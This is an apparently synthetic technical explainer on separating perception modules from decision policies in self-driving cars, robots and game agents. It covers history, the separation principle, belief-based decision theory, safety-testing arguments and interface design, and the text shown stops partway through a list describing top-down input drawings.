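# Separating perception from decision-making in self-driving cars, robots and game agents

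## What it means to separate perception from decision-making

A self-driving car, a mobile robot and a program that plays a video game from the screen all turn sensor readings into actions. Many engineers build such systems in two parts. A perception module turns the sensor readings into a short description of the situation, such as where the nearby cars are and how fast they are moving. A policy then chooses an action using only that description, not the camera images. Other engineers train a single network to go directly from images to steering, and much recent work falls between these two approaches.

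*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that separating perception from decision-making was standard in self-driving cars for more than two decades, and dates the industry's shift towards networks trained as a whole to 2024 and 2025. Supporters of the separation usually cite easier debugging, while critics cite errors that accumulate from one part to the next. Both claims depend on exactly what passes between the two parts.

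### Two functions and a parked van

A car is driving at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, along a shopping street. A delivery van is stopped at the kerb 30 metres ahead and sticks out slightly into the lane. Someone may be about to step out from behind it.

The *observation*, oₜ, is what the sensors deliver at moment t. Here that means a camera image and a cloud of lidar points, which are distances from a scanning laser. The *state*, sₜ, is the set of facts about the world that matter for the decision: the car's own speed, the van's position, the width of free lane beside it, and whether there is a person behind it and which way that person is walking. An observation can run to millions of numbers, while a usable state may need only a few dozen. The two halves are then two functions:

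ŝₜ = f(o₁, …, oₜ)  (the perception module)

aₜ = π(ŝₜ)  (the policy)

The hat on ŝ marks an estimate. The function f takes all the observations so far because speed cannot be estimated from a single image. Earlier images also help with hidden objects: a person who walked behind the van two seconds ago is probably still there, even if the latest image shows only the van. The action aₜ may be a steering angle and a brake pressure, or a path for the next few seconds that a simple controller follows.

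The *interface* consists of the data that f sends to π, along with their format, timing and stated uncertainty. In the van example, the perception module might send this ten times a second: own speed 10 m/s; lane 3.2 m wide; one van, stationary, 30 m ahead, 0.4 m into the lane; no pedestrians. The policy receives no other input. Suppose the camera image shows a pair of feet under the van's chassis. If the interface has no field for "feet visible, body not", the policy gets the same input as it would if nobody were behind the van.

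A *belief* is a probability distribution over possible states given everything observed so far, written bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | o₁, …, oₜ). (A full treatment also conditions on the car's own past actions.) If the belief assigns a 5% chance to somebody standing behind the van, a careful driver would slow down. An interface that passes only the most likely state would pass "nobody there" and discard the 5%.

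Real systems have separated perception from decision-making at different points. Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race in 2005, computed the probability that each patch of ground held an obstacle, allowing for errors in the car's estimated position. It then marked the patch "occupied" once the probability passed a threshold (Thrun, 2010, *Toward Robotic Cars*). Boss, a car from Carnegie Mellon University and its partners, kept a list of tracked vehicles and deleted any that its sensors had not detected for a certain time (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008, *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*). This rule is a sensible way to remove false detections, but if applied to people on foot, it would eventually delete a pedestrian who stopped behind a van.

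### Software with a body

Systems of this kind are *embedded*, meaning that the software acts through a physical or simulated body, must act in real time, and affects what it senses next through its actions. A program that labels photographs is not embedded, because its labels don't affect which photograph it sees next.

A car approaching the van has limited time to respond. Stanley and its successor Junior took about 300 milliseconds to react to new sensor data, by Thrun's figure, and a car at 10 m/s covers three metres in that time. Steering and braking are also partly ways of getting information. If the car pulls half a metre away from the kerb, its camera gets a better angle on the space behind the van, and if it slows down, it collects more images before it arrives. Boss also had a pair of pods above its front doors that could swivel a radar and a laser towards crossroads that fixed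 sensors might have missed.

Because of this loop, there are two ways to test the software. In an *open-loop test*, engineers feed it a recorded drive and compare its outputs with what the human driver did. If the human braked for the van and the software would have held its speed, the test records a disagreement. But the next recorded image still shows the human's slow approach, so the engineers don't learn what would have happened at full speed. In a *closed-loop test*, on a track or in a simulator, the software's action determines the next observation, so braking late leads to a near miss or a collision.

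### Two ways to learn, and what a simulator can give away

The policy can be hand-written rules, and for a long time it usually was. When engineers train it instead, they have two main methods.

*Imitation learning* starts from recordings of an expert. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to minimise the average of ℓ(π_θ(s), a), where a is the expert's action in situation s and ℓ measures the distance between the policy's action and the expert's. The method needs no definition of good driving. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift, in which small mistakes carry the car into positions that the expert never got into. The recordings don't cover these positions, so the next mistake is likely to be larger. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, still list covariate shift among the method's structural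 limits, along with its dependence on costly demonstrations and the scarcity of dangerous events in real driving data.

*Reinforcement learning* replaces the expert with a reward, such as points for progress and a large penalty for a collision, and the policy improves by trial and error. Because some trials must go wrong, nearly all of this work in driving has taken place in simulation. Chen, Wu and colleagues surveyed more than 270 papers in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2023, revised 2024) and knew of no driving network trained from raw sensors by reinforcement learning alone that could compete with imitation. They suspected that the learning signal was too weak to train a deep image-processing network. Reinforcement learning did work when the policy received a compact state, which is one practical reason to split the system. Developers have since moved towards using both methods in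 turn. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common recipe in which imitation produces a competent baseline and reinforcement learning then improves how the policy handles rare cases.

A simulator also holds the exact position of every object, including a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Facts like this, which the deployed sensors could not supply, are called *privileged information*. They make training much easier, but they can produce a policy that brakes for people who are hidden from its cameras.

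### From Shakey to the Urban Challenge

The split is about as old as mobile robotics. Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at SRI in California built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, a range finder and touch-sensitive whiskers. Its vision routines located objects, and its software kept a world model of logical statements, such as which room an object was in and whether a door was open. A planner called STRIPS then searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, includes a founding rule against extensive research on visual pattern recognition. The team thought existing methods were good enough for its purposes and wanted work on machine perception to "continue independently", so the split divided work between research groups as well as parts of the software from the start.

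It worked because the team simplified the environment to suit the camera. They painted the blocks red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings, and put dark moulding along the base of the walls. The model could also represent some uncertainty. It could hold a statement like "box 2 is either in room K2 or room K4", and it stored the likely error in the robot's position in a separate entry from the position itself, to make planning easier.

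Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, gave this design its usual name, sense-model-plan-act, and argued against it. In Shakey and similar robots at Stanford and Toulouse, he wrote, the planner "could ignore the actual world" and work inside the model. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) noted that these robots were extremely slow, that they spent most of their computing time on perception and model-building, and that nobody had extended them from static rooms to changing ones. Brooks considered complete models of the world both impossible to obtain and unnecessary. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he proposed dividing a robot by activity instead. Many simple behaviours run in parallel, each with its own connection from sensors to motors, and they exchange very little information with one another. Robots of this type ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. Streets are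 much harder for a robot to handle than offices, though, and his argument applies most strongly to *complete* models, so much of it does not apply to a policy that works from a dozen well-chosen numbers.

Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile dropped the world model in a different way. His ALVINN of 1988 was a small neural network that steered a van. *ALVINN* describes a network with 960 inputs from a 30-by-32 camera image, 256 from a laser range finder and one that fed back the brightness of the road. These connected to 29 hidden units, which connected to 45 outputs for directions from sharp left to sharp right and one for the brightness signal. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated road images. It then drove along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. A conventional image-processing system drove the same course about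 as accurately and twice as fast, but it ran on a faster computer and had taken months to tune, while ALVINN's training took half an hour.

Three years later the network learned from a human driver in about five minutes, then drove at up to 20 miles per hour. To get there, Pomerleau had to deal with covariate shift. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back to it. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau shifted each camera image sideways in software to make 14 extra views of a badly placed vehicle, and corrected the steering direction for each. ALVINN still had limits that matter beside a parked van. It controlled only direction, and Pomerleau left stopping for obstacles to future work. At a fork in the road, the 1988 network could swing between the two branches.

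The modular design had a major public success in 2007, when the American defence research agency DARPA staged the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars in a mock city with other traffic. Boss won and Junior came second. Boss's perception software gave the rest of the system a model with three main parts: a map of static obstacles, a list of moving vehicles, and the car's own position relative to the road. Layers of planning software then chose a route, a manoeuvre and finally an exact path. This partly answers Brooks, since Boss modelled a changing street fast enough to drive in it. However, Boss relied on a road map from the organisers and an expensive set of lasers and radars, and its model was far from complete, with no separate category for pedestrians among its three main parts.

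In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) named these two established traditions and proposed an approach between them. In *mediated perception*, which Boss used, the system recognises everything relevant in the scene, assembles a world model, then decides. *Behaviour reflex* maps images directly to actions, as ALVINN did. Chen and colleagues objected to behaviour reflex because human drivers act differently in near-identical scenes (one follows the slow car ahead, another overtakes it), so a network trained on their steering gets contradictory training examples. In the proposed alternative, *direct perception*, a network estimates only the few quantities that the driving decision needs.

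Their version had 13 of them: the car's angle to the road, and distances to lane markings and to the cars ahead. A hand-written controller did the rest, with a steering rule that fits on one line:

steering = C × (angle − distance from lane centre / road width)

where C is a coefficient that varies with driving conditions. The team trained the network on 484,815 screenshots from 12 hours of play in a racing game, taking the correct values from the game engine, and reported that the system drove in the game without collisions. Its estimates of the distance to other cars were reliable up to about 30 metres, which at the controller's normal 72 km/h is a second and a half of driving. Nor could the forward camera show a car that the system had just overtaken. The controller covered that gap with a timer, on the assumption that other traffic was always slower. The assumption suited the game and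 would be dangerous on a motorway. It also shows how a fact missing from the interface can return as a guess inside the policy.

### Four arrangements

Mediated perception and direct perception both separate perception from decision-making, but they differ in how much information the first part passes to the second. How engineers train the two parts is a separate choice, and four arrangements are common.

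In a *cascade*, separate teams or procedures produce the perception module and the policy, and the two are combined only at run time. Shakey, Boss and DeepDriving are all cascades, since the policy can be either learned or hand-written. If the perception module misses the pedestrian beside the van, the policy keeps the car moving, and its training has not prepared it for that mistake.

A *teacher and student* pair separates perception from decision-making during training but may not keep them separate afterwards. The teacher is a policy that learns in a simulator from the true state, often with privileged information, and the student learns to produce the same actions from sensor data. Chen, Wu and colleagues give the example of Roach, a reinforcement-learning agent that drives from a perfect overhead map and generates demonstrations for a second agent that has no such map. Only the student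 goes into the car, and it may have no readable internal state.

*Jointly trained modules* are distinct perception and planning parts trained towards a single goal. Training adjusts the perception module's parameters θ and the policy's parameters φ together to reduce ℓ(π_φ(f_θ(o)), a), so an error in the planned path also changes how the system processes images. If training penalises late braking beside vans, it pushes the perception module to detect pedestrians' feet visible under a van, even if nobody labelled feet in the data. The perception module often passes on learned numerical features, which can hold more information than a list of boxes but are harder for a person to read. Xu and colleagues name UniAD, MP3 and DiffStack as examples.

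An *undivided network* is a single function from observation to action, a = g(o), with no designed boundary between perception and decision-making. ALVINN is the classic case. Something like perception may still develop inside the network. When Pomerleau examined networks trained on a two-lane highway, he found hidden units that responded to the painted lines. But engineers had not specified those units, and other modules could not rely on them.

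The literature uses these terms less consistently than this list suggests, and "end-to-end" varies most. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, uses it for a single learned module that replaces all the others, while Chen, Wu and colleagues use it for any system that can be trained as a whole, including those with separate parts. The "structured" end-to-end systems in *PRISM* (2026) are roughly what Xu and colleagues call "modular" ones. Some designs are hard to classify under any definition. In one family of driving agents that Chen, Wu and colleagues describe, researchers first train an image network on tasks such as labelling each pixel as road, car or pavement. They then freeze it and train a small policy on its internal features by reinforcement learning. This is a cascade because the two halves train separately, even though the interface between them consists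 of numbers that no engineer chose and nobody can interpret as a van or a pedestrian.

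## Deciding whether the separation is sound

Engineers often split a system because it is convenient, without knowing whether a system designed as a whole would act better. Theory gives an exact answer in two cases. For a narrow class of control problems, a policy can be optimal while acting only on the perception module's single best guess. For a much wider class, a split system can still be optimal if the perception module passes on its full probability distribution over possible states. Neither result covers most driving software, which faces the harder problems but passes on something close to a best guess.

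### When the best guess is enough

Take a car that only has to keep to the middle of its lane. The state is its sideways offset and heading, and the action is a steering angle. The *separation principle* applies if the problem has this form:

sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B aₜ + wₜ

oₜ = C sₜ + vₜ

cost = E[ Σ (sₜᵀ Q sₜ + aₜᵀ R aₜ) ]

The first line describes how the car moves, the second how its observations depend on the state, and the third the average cost to minimise. A, B and C are known matrices, w and v are Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve), and Q and R set the penalties for being off-centre and for steering hard. The optimal policy is aₜ = K ŝₜ, as Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) set out for the continuous-time version in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*. The estimate ŝₜ comes from a *Kalman filter*, which predicts the next state from the last estimate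 and action, then corrects the prediction towards the new observation. The noisier the sensor, the smaller the correction. K is the matrix that would be optimal if the sensors were perfect. One team can therefore design the filter without knowing the goal, while another computes K without knowing anything about the sensors.

This is less obvious than it looks. An estimate with the smallest possible error need not lead to the cheapest actions, a point that *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes before giving the proof. The proof rests on two facts. After some rearranging, the only part of the cost that the policy can influence is the penalty for departing from the ideal action Ks. In one dimension, and leaving out the weight R, that penalty averages

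E[(a − Ks)²] = (a − Kŝ)² + K²σ²

where σ² is the variance of the estimation error. No choice of a changes the last term, so the best the policy can do is set a = Kŝ. If the estimated offset is 20 centimetres, the car should steer by the same amount whether the estimate is typically wrong by 2 centimetres or by 30.

σ² does not depend on earlier actions either. The filter receives the action as an input, so the term Ba appears in both the car's motion and the filter's prediction, and it cancels out of the error. Georgiou and Lindquist describe assuming this without proof as a common mistake in the early literature. In continuous time, one must first prove that no nonlinear policy can extract extra information from the data.

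*The modularity of action and perception revisited* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2018) compares the separation principle with theories of the modular mind and lists five conditions for it: linear dynamics and observations, Gaussian noise, known noise variances, a quadratic cost, and an estimator that receives the system's actions as input. Baltieri and Buckley think a system can meet the first four approximately, but find it unclear what meeting the fifth approximately would mean. A robot can easily meet the fifth, but this requires a connection from the policy back to the perception module. Without that connection, when a self-driving car starts to brake, its perception module may attribute part of the change in the image to the movement of a van in view.

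Camera images badly violate the conditions. Pixel values are not a linear function of a pedestrian's position, and the disturbances include shadows and objects that block the view. Part of the guarantee still holds if a trained network converts each image into a position with a known maximum error, because the controller can then treat the network as an imperfect position sensor. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) bounds the loss from treating the network's estimates as exact, in terms of the network's error and the controller's sensitivity to measurement noise. The error bound holds only near the training data, so the guarantee in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) covers a region around that data, and the controller has to keep the system inside it.

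### The belief as a complete summary

The more general setting is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions with costs, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the probability of each observation given the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought methods for such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Nothing has to be linear or Gaussian. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

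bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ P(oₜ₊₁ | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, aₜ) bₜ(s)

The sum predicts where the world has moved, and the factor in front raises the probability of states that would explain the new observation.

The central theorem is that some optimal policy depends on the past only through the current belief. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits the result to work by Åström in 1965. For each available action, the belief determines the expected cost and the probability of every next observation, and therefore of every next belief. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same forecasts, so treating them differently cannot improve a policy.

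A split system therefore loses nothing if the perception module computes the exact belief and the interface passes on all of it. This also explains why the lane-keeping car needs so little information from perception. In the linear-Gaussian problem, the belief is a bell curve, which a mean and a covariance describe completely. Engineers can compute in advance how the covariance will change over time, so the perception module only has to send the mean.

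On a street, the belief is too large to handle. If twenty road users may each wait or go, there are 2²⁰ joint states, about a million, before counting positions and speeds. Finding the optimal policy is also PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient general algorithm for it. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that even finding an approximately optimal policy is PSPACE-hard. Real interfaces pass on less than the full belief, and the loss depends on what they leave out.

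### What a single guess costs

A pedestrian stands at the kerb. The perception module uses everything in the images and estimates a 90% chance that she will wait and a 10% chance that she will step out. Hitting her counts as a loss of 1,000 units and braking as a loss of 5, and braking always prevents the collision.

If the interface carries only the most likely state, the policy receives "waiting" and drives on, with an expected loss of 0.10 × 1,000 = 100. A policy that received the 10% probability of the other state would brake, with a loss of 5. Braking is better whenever that probability, p, satisfies p × 1,000 > 5, or p > 0.5%. An interface that carries only the most likely state doesn't change its message until p reaches 50%, which is 100 times the threshold for braking.

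Passing the average state instead of the most likely one doesn't help. If she has a 90% chance of being at the kerb and a 10% chance of being two metres into the road, her average position is 20 centimetres into the road, where she will almost certainly not be. The average worked for lane-keeping because the penalty there was quadratic, so it was small for small errors and the same for errors to the left and right.

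An engineer could instead have the perception module send "stepping out" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5%. That fixes this one decision, but the 0.5% comes from the penalties assigned to braking and collision, so the perception module now contains part of the policy. If a lorry is following closely and the penalty for braking is 50 instead of 5, the right threshold becomes 5%, and the perception module would need information about how the lorry affects the decision.

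Bozkurt and colleagues worked out how much a *certainty-equivalent* policy, one that treats any estimate as exact, can lose by doing so. If costs and dynamics change smoothly with the state and the estimate is never wrong by more than r, the loss is at most 2rL, where L measures how steeply present and future costs change with the state. Suppose the lane-keeping cost changes by at most 10 units per metre and the estimate is accurate to within 10 centimetres. For a single decision, the loss is then at most 2 units. Near a pedestrian, the same 10 centimetres can separate a near miss from a collision. If a collision costs 1,000 units, L is 10,000 per metre and the bound is 2,000, twice the cost of the collision, so it guarantees nothing. If the interface also rounds positions into cells of radius R, the error in the bound grows from r to r + 2R.

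These results support passing point estimates for quantities such as lane offset, where a small error does little harm, but they don't support doing so for whether a person is about to step into the road.

### When the best action is to look

The car could also edge forward until its camera can see behind the van. Suppose the delay carries a penalty of 1 and the view shows for certain whether someone is stepping out. Nine times in ten the car then drives on with no further penalty, and one time in ten it brakes, for a penalty of 5. The expected total penalty is 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, compared with 5 for braking straight away and 100 for driving on without looking.

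A policy that treats its estimate as certain will never edge forward to look. If the estimate is "waiting", driving on has a penalty of 0 and edging forward has a penalty of 1. If the estimate is "stepping out", braking has a penalty of 5, while edging forward and then braking has a penalty of 6. Edging forward is worse in both cases because its only benefit is to remove a doubt that the policy does not represent. Bozkurt and colleagues make the same point about any problem in which an agent can accept a penalty to learn the true state.

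The interface must pass probabilities here, but the policy must also plan for what it will see later. Sutton and Barto, in their teaching slides *Partial Observability*, describe a shortcut called QMDP, which computes the value of each action as if the state were visible and ignores the observation model. The usual version then averages those values, weighted by the belief. It would brake correctly for the pedestrian at the kerb, but it in effect assumes that all doubt will disappear after the next step whatever the car does, so it gives actions no credit for the information they reveal. If holding back for a second carries a penalty of 0.5 and reveals nothing, QMDP ranks holding back above edging forward.

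A look also has to be accurate enough to change the decision. In the slides' standard exercise, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Listening carries a small penalty and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Two reports that agree raise the probability that the tiger is behind the door they indicate from 50% to 97%. At the kerb, one look with the same accuracy would be useless, because the car would brake whatever the result. Even a report of "clear" would lower the chance that the pedestrian steps out only from 10% to 1.9%, which is still above the 0.5% threshold for braking.

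A controller may need both to steer a system and to probe it. Control theorists have studied this conflict for decades as *dual control*, which goes back to Feldbaum. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) recounts the history. Bar-Shalom and Tse proved that, with linear dynamics and quadratic cost, acting on the estimate is optimal if actions cannot change how accurately the controller knows the state. They also claimed the converse, but Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in that part of the proof and gave a counterexample.

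Actions can affect accuracy even in a simple model. Corva's model is linear and Gaussian, except that the sensor's noise variance grows with distance, as 1 + x² at position x. In a one-step example, staying at x = 0 yields about three times as much information as moving to x = 2. A car's camera similarly gets less accurate with distance, since a distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels.

The loss can be severe. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies linear systems in which the action also changes what the sensor measures. In some cases the standard controller's action exactly cancels the signal, so the sensor measures only noise. If the measurement noise is low enough, that action is a local maximum of the cost function. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) gives an example closer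 to edging past a van. One control input adds to the cost function and does not affect the state, so the standard controller never uses it, but without that input the sensor provides no information about the state.

### Proving that a system is safe enough

The comparison so far has assumed that all the probabilities are known, but developers have to learn them from data. The best-known formal argument for splitting concerns this learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) presented it in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, where "semantic abstraction" means building a system from modules with a clear meaning. Both worked at Mobileye, a supplier of camera-based driving systems, and so had a commercial interest in the answer.

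The argument starts with a whole system that should fail in at most a fraction ε of situations. If its true failure rate is 2ε, testers will need 1/(2ε) examples on average to see one failure. With far fewer, they cannot tell this system from one that meets the target, so checking the whole system takes on the order of 1/ε examples. Training it would probably take several orders of magnitude more.

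Now suppose that a dangerous event g happens only if T separate failures z₁, …, z_T occur together. For example, the camera software misses a car, the radar software misses the same car, and the car is in a dangerous position. (The last of these is a fact about traffic, but the mathematics treats it in the same way.) The authors call a failure *c-approximately independent* of the earlier ones if they make it at most c times as likely as usual:

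P(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) ≤ c × P(zₜ)

Multiplying the terms gives P(g) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T). In the paper's example, three failures each have a probability of one in a million and c is 1.1, so the bound is 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or 1.331 × 10⁻¹⁸ (the paper prints 1.34).

Testers never have to observe the joint failure. They need only bound each separate failure at one in a million, and by the paper's formula about 16 million examples without a failure are enough to do this for all three with 95% confidence. Direct testing to the same standard would take nearly 10¹⁹ examples. The saving depends heavily on c:

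| How far one failure raises the chance of the next | Bound in the paper's form, c³p³ | Tighter bound, c²p³ |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1.1 | 1.3 in 10¹⁸ | 1.2 in 10¹⁸ |
| c = 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 10¹² |
| c = 1,000,000 (full dependence) | 1, so no guarantee | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The tighter column drops one factor of c because the first failure has no earlier failure to depend on. With full dependence, the three modules always fail together and are no safer than one. Moving from c = 1.1 to full dependence makes joint failure about a trillion times more likely, and testing the modules separately would not reveal this increase.

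The product also covers less of the system than it may seem to. It applies to redundant parts that must all fail. A perception module and a policy in a cascade are not redundant, since a serious failure of either can cause a crash, so their failure probabilities add. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do add them when they turn to the full system:

P(system fails) ≤ 2 × Σ P(gⱼ) + P(system fails | every sub-module worked)

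They assume that the final term is close to zero and give the example of a tyre exploding. But the term also includes every crash in which each module met its specification and the specification left something out, such as a pair of feet visible under a van. Showing by testing alone that this term is below ε again takes on the order of 1/ε examples. Redundancy also doesn't require splitting perception from policy. If a car braked whenever either of two undivided networks would brake, the networks' failure probabilities would multiply in the same way, provided their failures were independent.

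### Evidence on independence

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue for independence without giving measurements. They say that a car in a dangerous position is easier to detect than an average car because it is close, and that unusual vehicles are more often at the roadside than directly ahead. This is plausible for cars on a motorway. It fits pedestrians less well, since a person who walks out from behind a van is in danger largely because the van hid her, and the van blocks both the camera and the lidar.

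Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested the assumption in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They agree that direct testing is hopeless. From German road deaths in 2019, they estimated that showing a perception system to be clearly safer than human drivers would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two fully independent subsystems would cut this to about 52 million in the best case. For two subsystems that each fail with probability p and whose failures have correlation ρ, however, the chance that both fail is about

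ρp + p²

When p is tiny, the first term dominates even if the correlation is weak. A correlation of 0.01 reduces the test data needed by a factor of about 100 at most, which leaves tens of billions of images after statistical corrections.

They then measured ρ, the correlation between errors, in pairs of small image-recognition networks. When both networks learned from the same images, ρ was 0.71 for handwritten letters and about 0.74 for small colour photographs. Using separate training images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.66, while using a different architecture made almost no difference. Training two networks to make different mistakes lowered ρ below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different angles, as a stand-in for different sensors, had a ρ of about 0.25.

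In the 2016 argument, c is roughly 1 + ρ/p, where p is each module's failure rate and ρ is the correlation between their failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, c = 1.1 requires a correlation of about one in ten million. With a correlation of 0.25, c would be about 250,000, and the two modules would fail together once in four million cases rather than once in a trillion, as they would if their failures were independent. That extrapolation is uncertain, because the networks in these experiments were wrong on roughly 10% to 35% of images, and nobody knows whether very rare errors are correlated to the same degree. According to the paper on these experiments, the findings do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically. By the paper's calculation, proving that a correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. In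 driving data, misses also cluster in time, so successive images are not separate tests.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorem is correct, but the evidence so far gives no reason to assume that c is anywhere near 1.1. Redundant sensors can still make a car safer, but testing them separately doesn't show by how much.

### What the interface throws away

The main theoretical argument against splitting is that processing cannot add information. If the estimate ŝ is computed from the observations o alone, then for any quantity z that matters to the decision,

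I(z; ŝ) ≤ I(z; o)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the *data processing inequality*. A parallel result holds for costs. Every policy that uses ŝ is also available to a system that has o, since that system could compute ŝ for itself. The best policy using o is therefore at least as good as the best policy using ŝ. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the general form of this theorem: extra information cannot lower the value that an optimal decision-maker attains.

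The feet under the van show how an interface can increase the average loss even when every message it carries is accurate and the policy makes the best use of them. Suppose that in 10,000 drives past parked vans, a hidden person steps out 40 times. Feet are visible on 100 of those drives, including 30 of the 40. If the interface cannot convey the feet, the policy has only the overall risk of 0.4% to act on. This is below the 0.5% threshold, so it correctly drives on, with an average loss of 4 per drive. A system that used the feet would brake on the 100 drives and drive on in the rest, where 10 people still step out. Its average loss would be (100 × 5 + 10 × 1,000) / 10,000 = 1.05. The interface therefore adds almost 3 units of loss per drive.

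Instead of a field for feet, the interface could carry the probability that a hidden person will step out, provided that the perception module computes it from the whole image. The module would then send 30% on the drives with visible feet and 0.1% on the others, and the policy would make the same choices as a system that receives the whole image. This is consistent with the inequality, whose two sides are equal when ŝ keeps everything in o that bears on z. The danger is that designers may fix the interface before they know which facts bear on the decision.

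Achille and Soatto (2017) proved in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* that if a learned representation's probability distribution is enough to predict future costs as well as the full history would, then some optimal policy uses only that distribution. The representation can leave out lighting and surface texture wherever these don't affect the costs. Their proof doesn't show how to find that policy, and they warn that representing the distribution exactly may take infinitely many numbers. But the result suggests that developers can check an interface by training one model to predict collisions from the interface data and another to predict them from the interface data plus the images. If the second does better on new drives, the interface is discarding useful information.

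The argument from lost information also assumes an optimal decision-maker, and trained policies aren't optimal. A policy that learns from images has to work out which of a million pixel values matter from a limited number of examples, and it may rely on a coincidence, such as a shadow that happened to appear whenever the human driver braked. A policy that receives twelve relevant numbers can't make that particular mistake. The images can only help if the data is unlimited, so with the data developers have, a compact state that leaves out the feet may still produce the better driver.

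## Choosing the state passed from perception to the policy

Engineers who separate perception from the policy have to decide what the compact state contains. The options range from about a dozen numbers to large grids of learned features. They differ in how much labelling they need, how easily a person can check them, and what information about the street they leave out. In the running example, the car is 30 metres from a parked van that sticks out 0.4 metres into the lane, and a pair of feet is visible under the van.

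### A few driving quantities

DeepDriving, the 2015 racing-game system, passes its controller 13 numbers, none of which describes a person. One gives the car's angle to the road. While the car is inside a lane, seven others give its distances to four lane markings and to the next car in the left, middle and right lanes. While the car straddles a marking, the remaining five replace those seven. Near the van, the state would give the car's position in its lane and possibly "next car in this lane: 30 metres". The numbers can't express that the van is only partly in the lane, so the controller would either treat the lane as blocked or ignore the van.

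The game engine supplies labels without manual annotation, and anyone can check a distance in metres against a measurement. On test tracks, Chen and colleagues found average errors of 16 to 19 centimetres in the distances to lane markings while the car was inside a lane, but 4.7 metres in the distance to the next car ahead. They also trained a network to steer through traffic directly from images, and it often hit the cars in front. However, that network learned from only about a sixth as many images, which biases the comparison in favour of the 13 numbers.

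For real streets, the team used KITTI, a set of recordings from European roads. Most of its images showed no lane markings, so they dropped the lane distances and had a new network estimate the position of the nearest car in each of three strips: straight ahead, to the left and to the right. The network's average error was 6.3 metres, about the same as that of a standard car detector of the time.

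Conditional Affordance Learning, a later system of this kind that passes six quantities to a hand-designed controller, did badly in simulated city driving. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (Behl, Chitta and colleagues, 2020) reports its results in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, the system completed 25% of trips on empty streets and 10% in dense traffic, while a network that drove directly from camera images completed 71% and 31%. Both the controller and the choice of quantities may have contributed to the poor results.

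### Object lists and lane lines

A *vectorised state* lists every nearby road user and lane line as numbers. In *TerraTransfer++*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on such lists. Each road user's entry gives its size, its type, and its position, velocity and heading relative to the car. Each road line is a chain of points, also relative to the car. The van's entry would be roughly "vehicle, 30 metres ahead, stationary, 6 metres by 2". One small network processes each entry separately, and the policy keeps only the largest value of each resulting feature across all entries, so the list can have any length and order.

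The labels consist of a detailed road map and three-dimensional boxes around road users. Driving datasets already include both, and software can produce many of the boxes automatically. Because the labels contain nothing about how to drive, developers can reuse them with another policy or another set of cameras, as Xiong and colleagues point out. The entries are also easy to check, because each has a unit and an engineer can plot the van's listed position over a lidar scan.

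The list drops anything that has no field. A cyclist signalling a turn has the same box as a cyclist with both hands on the handlebars. When a driver ahead touches the brakes, the brake lights come on before the car slows measurably, but the car's entry changes only when its speed does. If the parked van's reversing lights come on, its entry still reads "stationary". Engineers can add a field for lights, but they then need labels for it, a perception module that detects the lights, and a simulator in which the lights behave realistically.

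A pair of feet visible under a van is also hard to record as a pedestrian entry, which needs a size, a heading and a velocity. The perception module can tell little about any of these from the feet alone, so it has to guess the missing values or leave the person out.

### Top-down drawings

The same facts can also be drawn as a picture from above. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) treats such drawings and object lists as the two main types of input for a planner, and Waymo's ChauffeurNet is a well-known system that drives from drawings. A drawing stays the same size however many cars are nearby, and it shows the van and the lane edge next to each other, where an image-processing network can easily compare them.

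*Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a full specification. The drawing covers a square 192 metres across, at 0.25 metres per pixel, in four layers:

- other road users, with pixel values proportional to their speed
- the drivable surface, with pixel values for the speed limit
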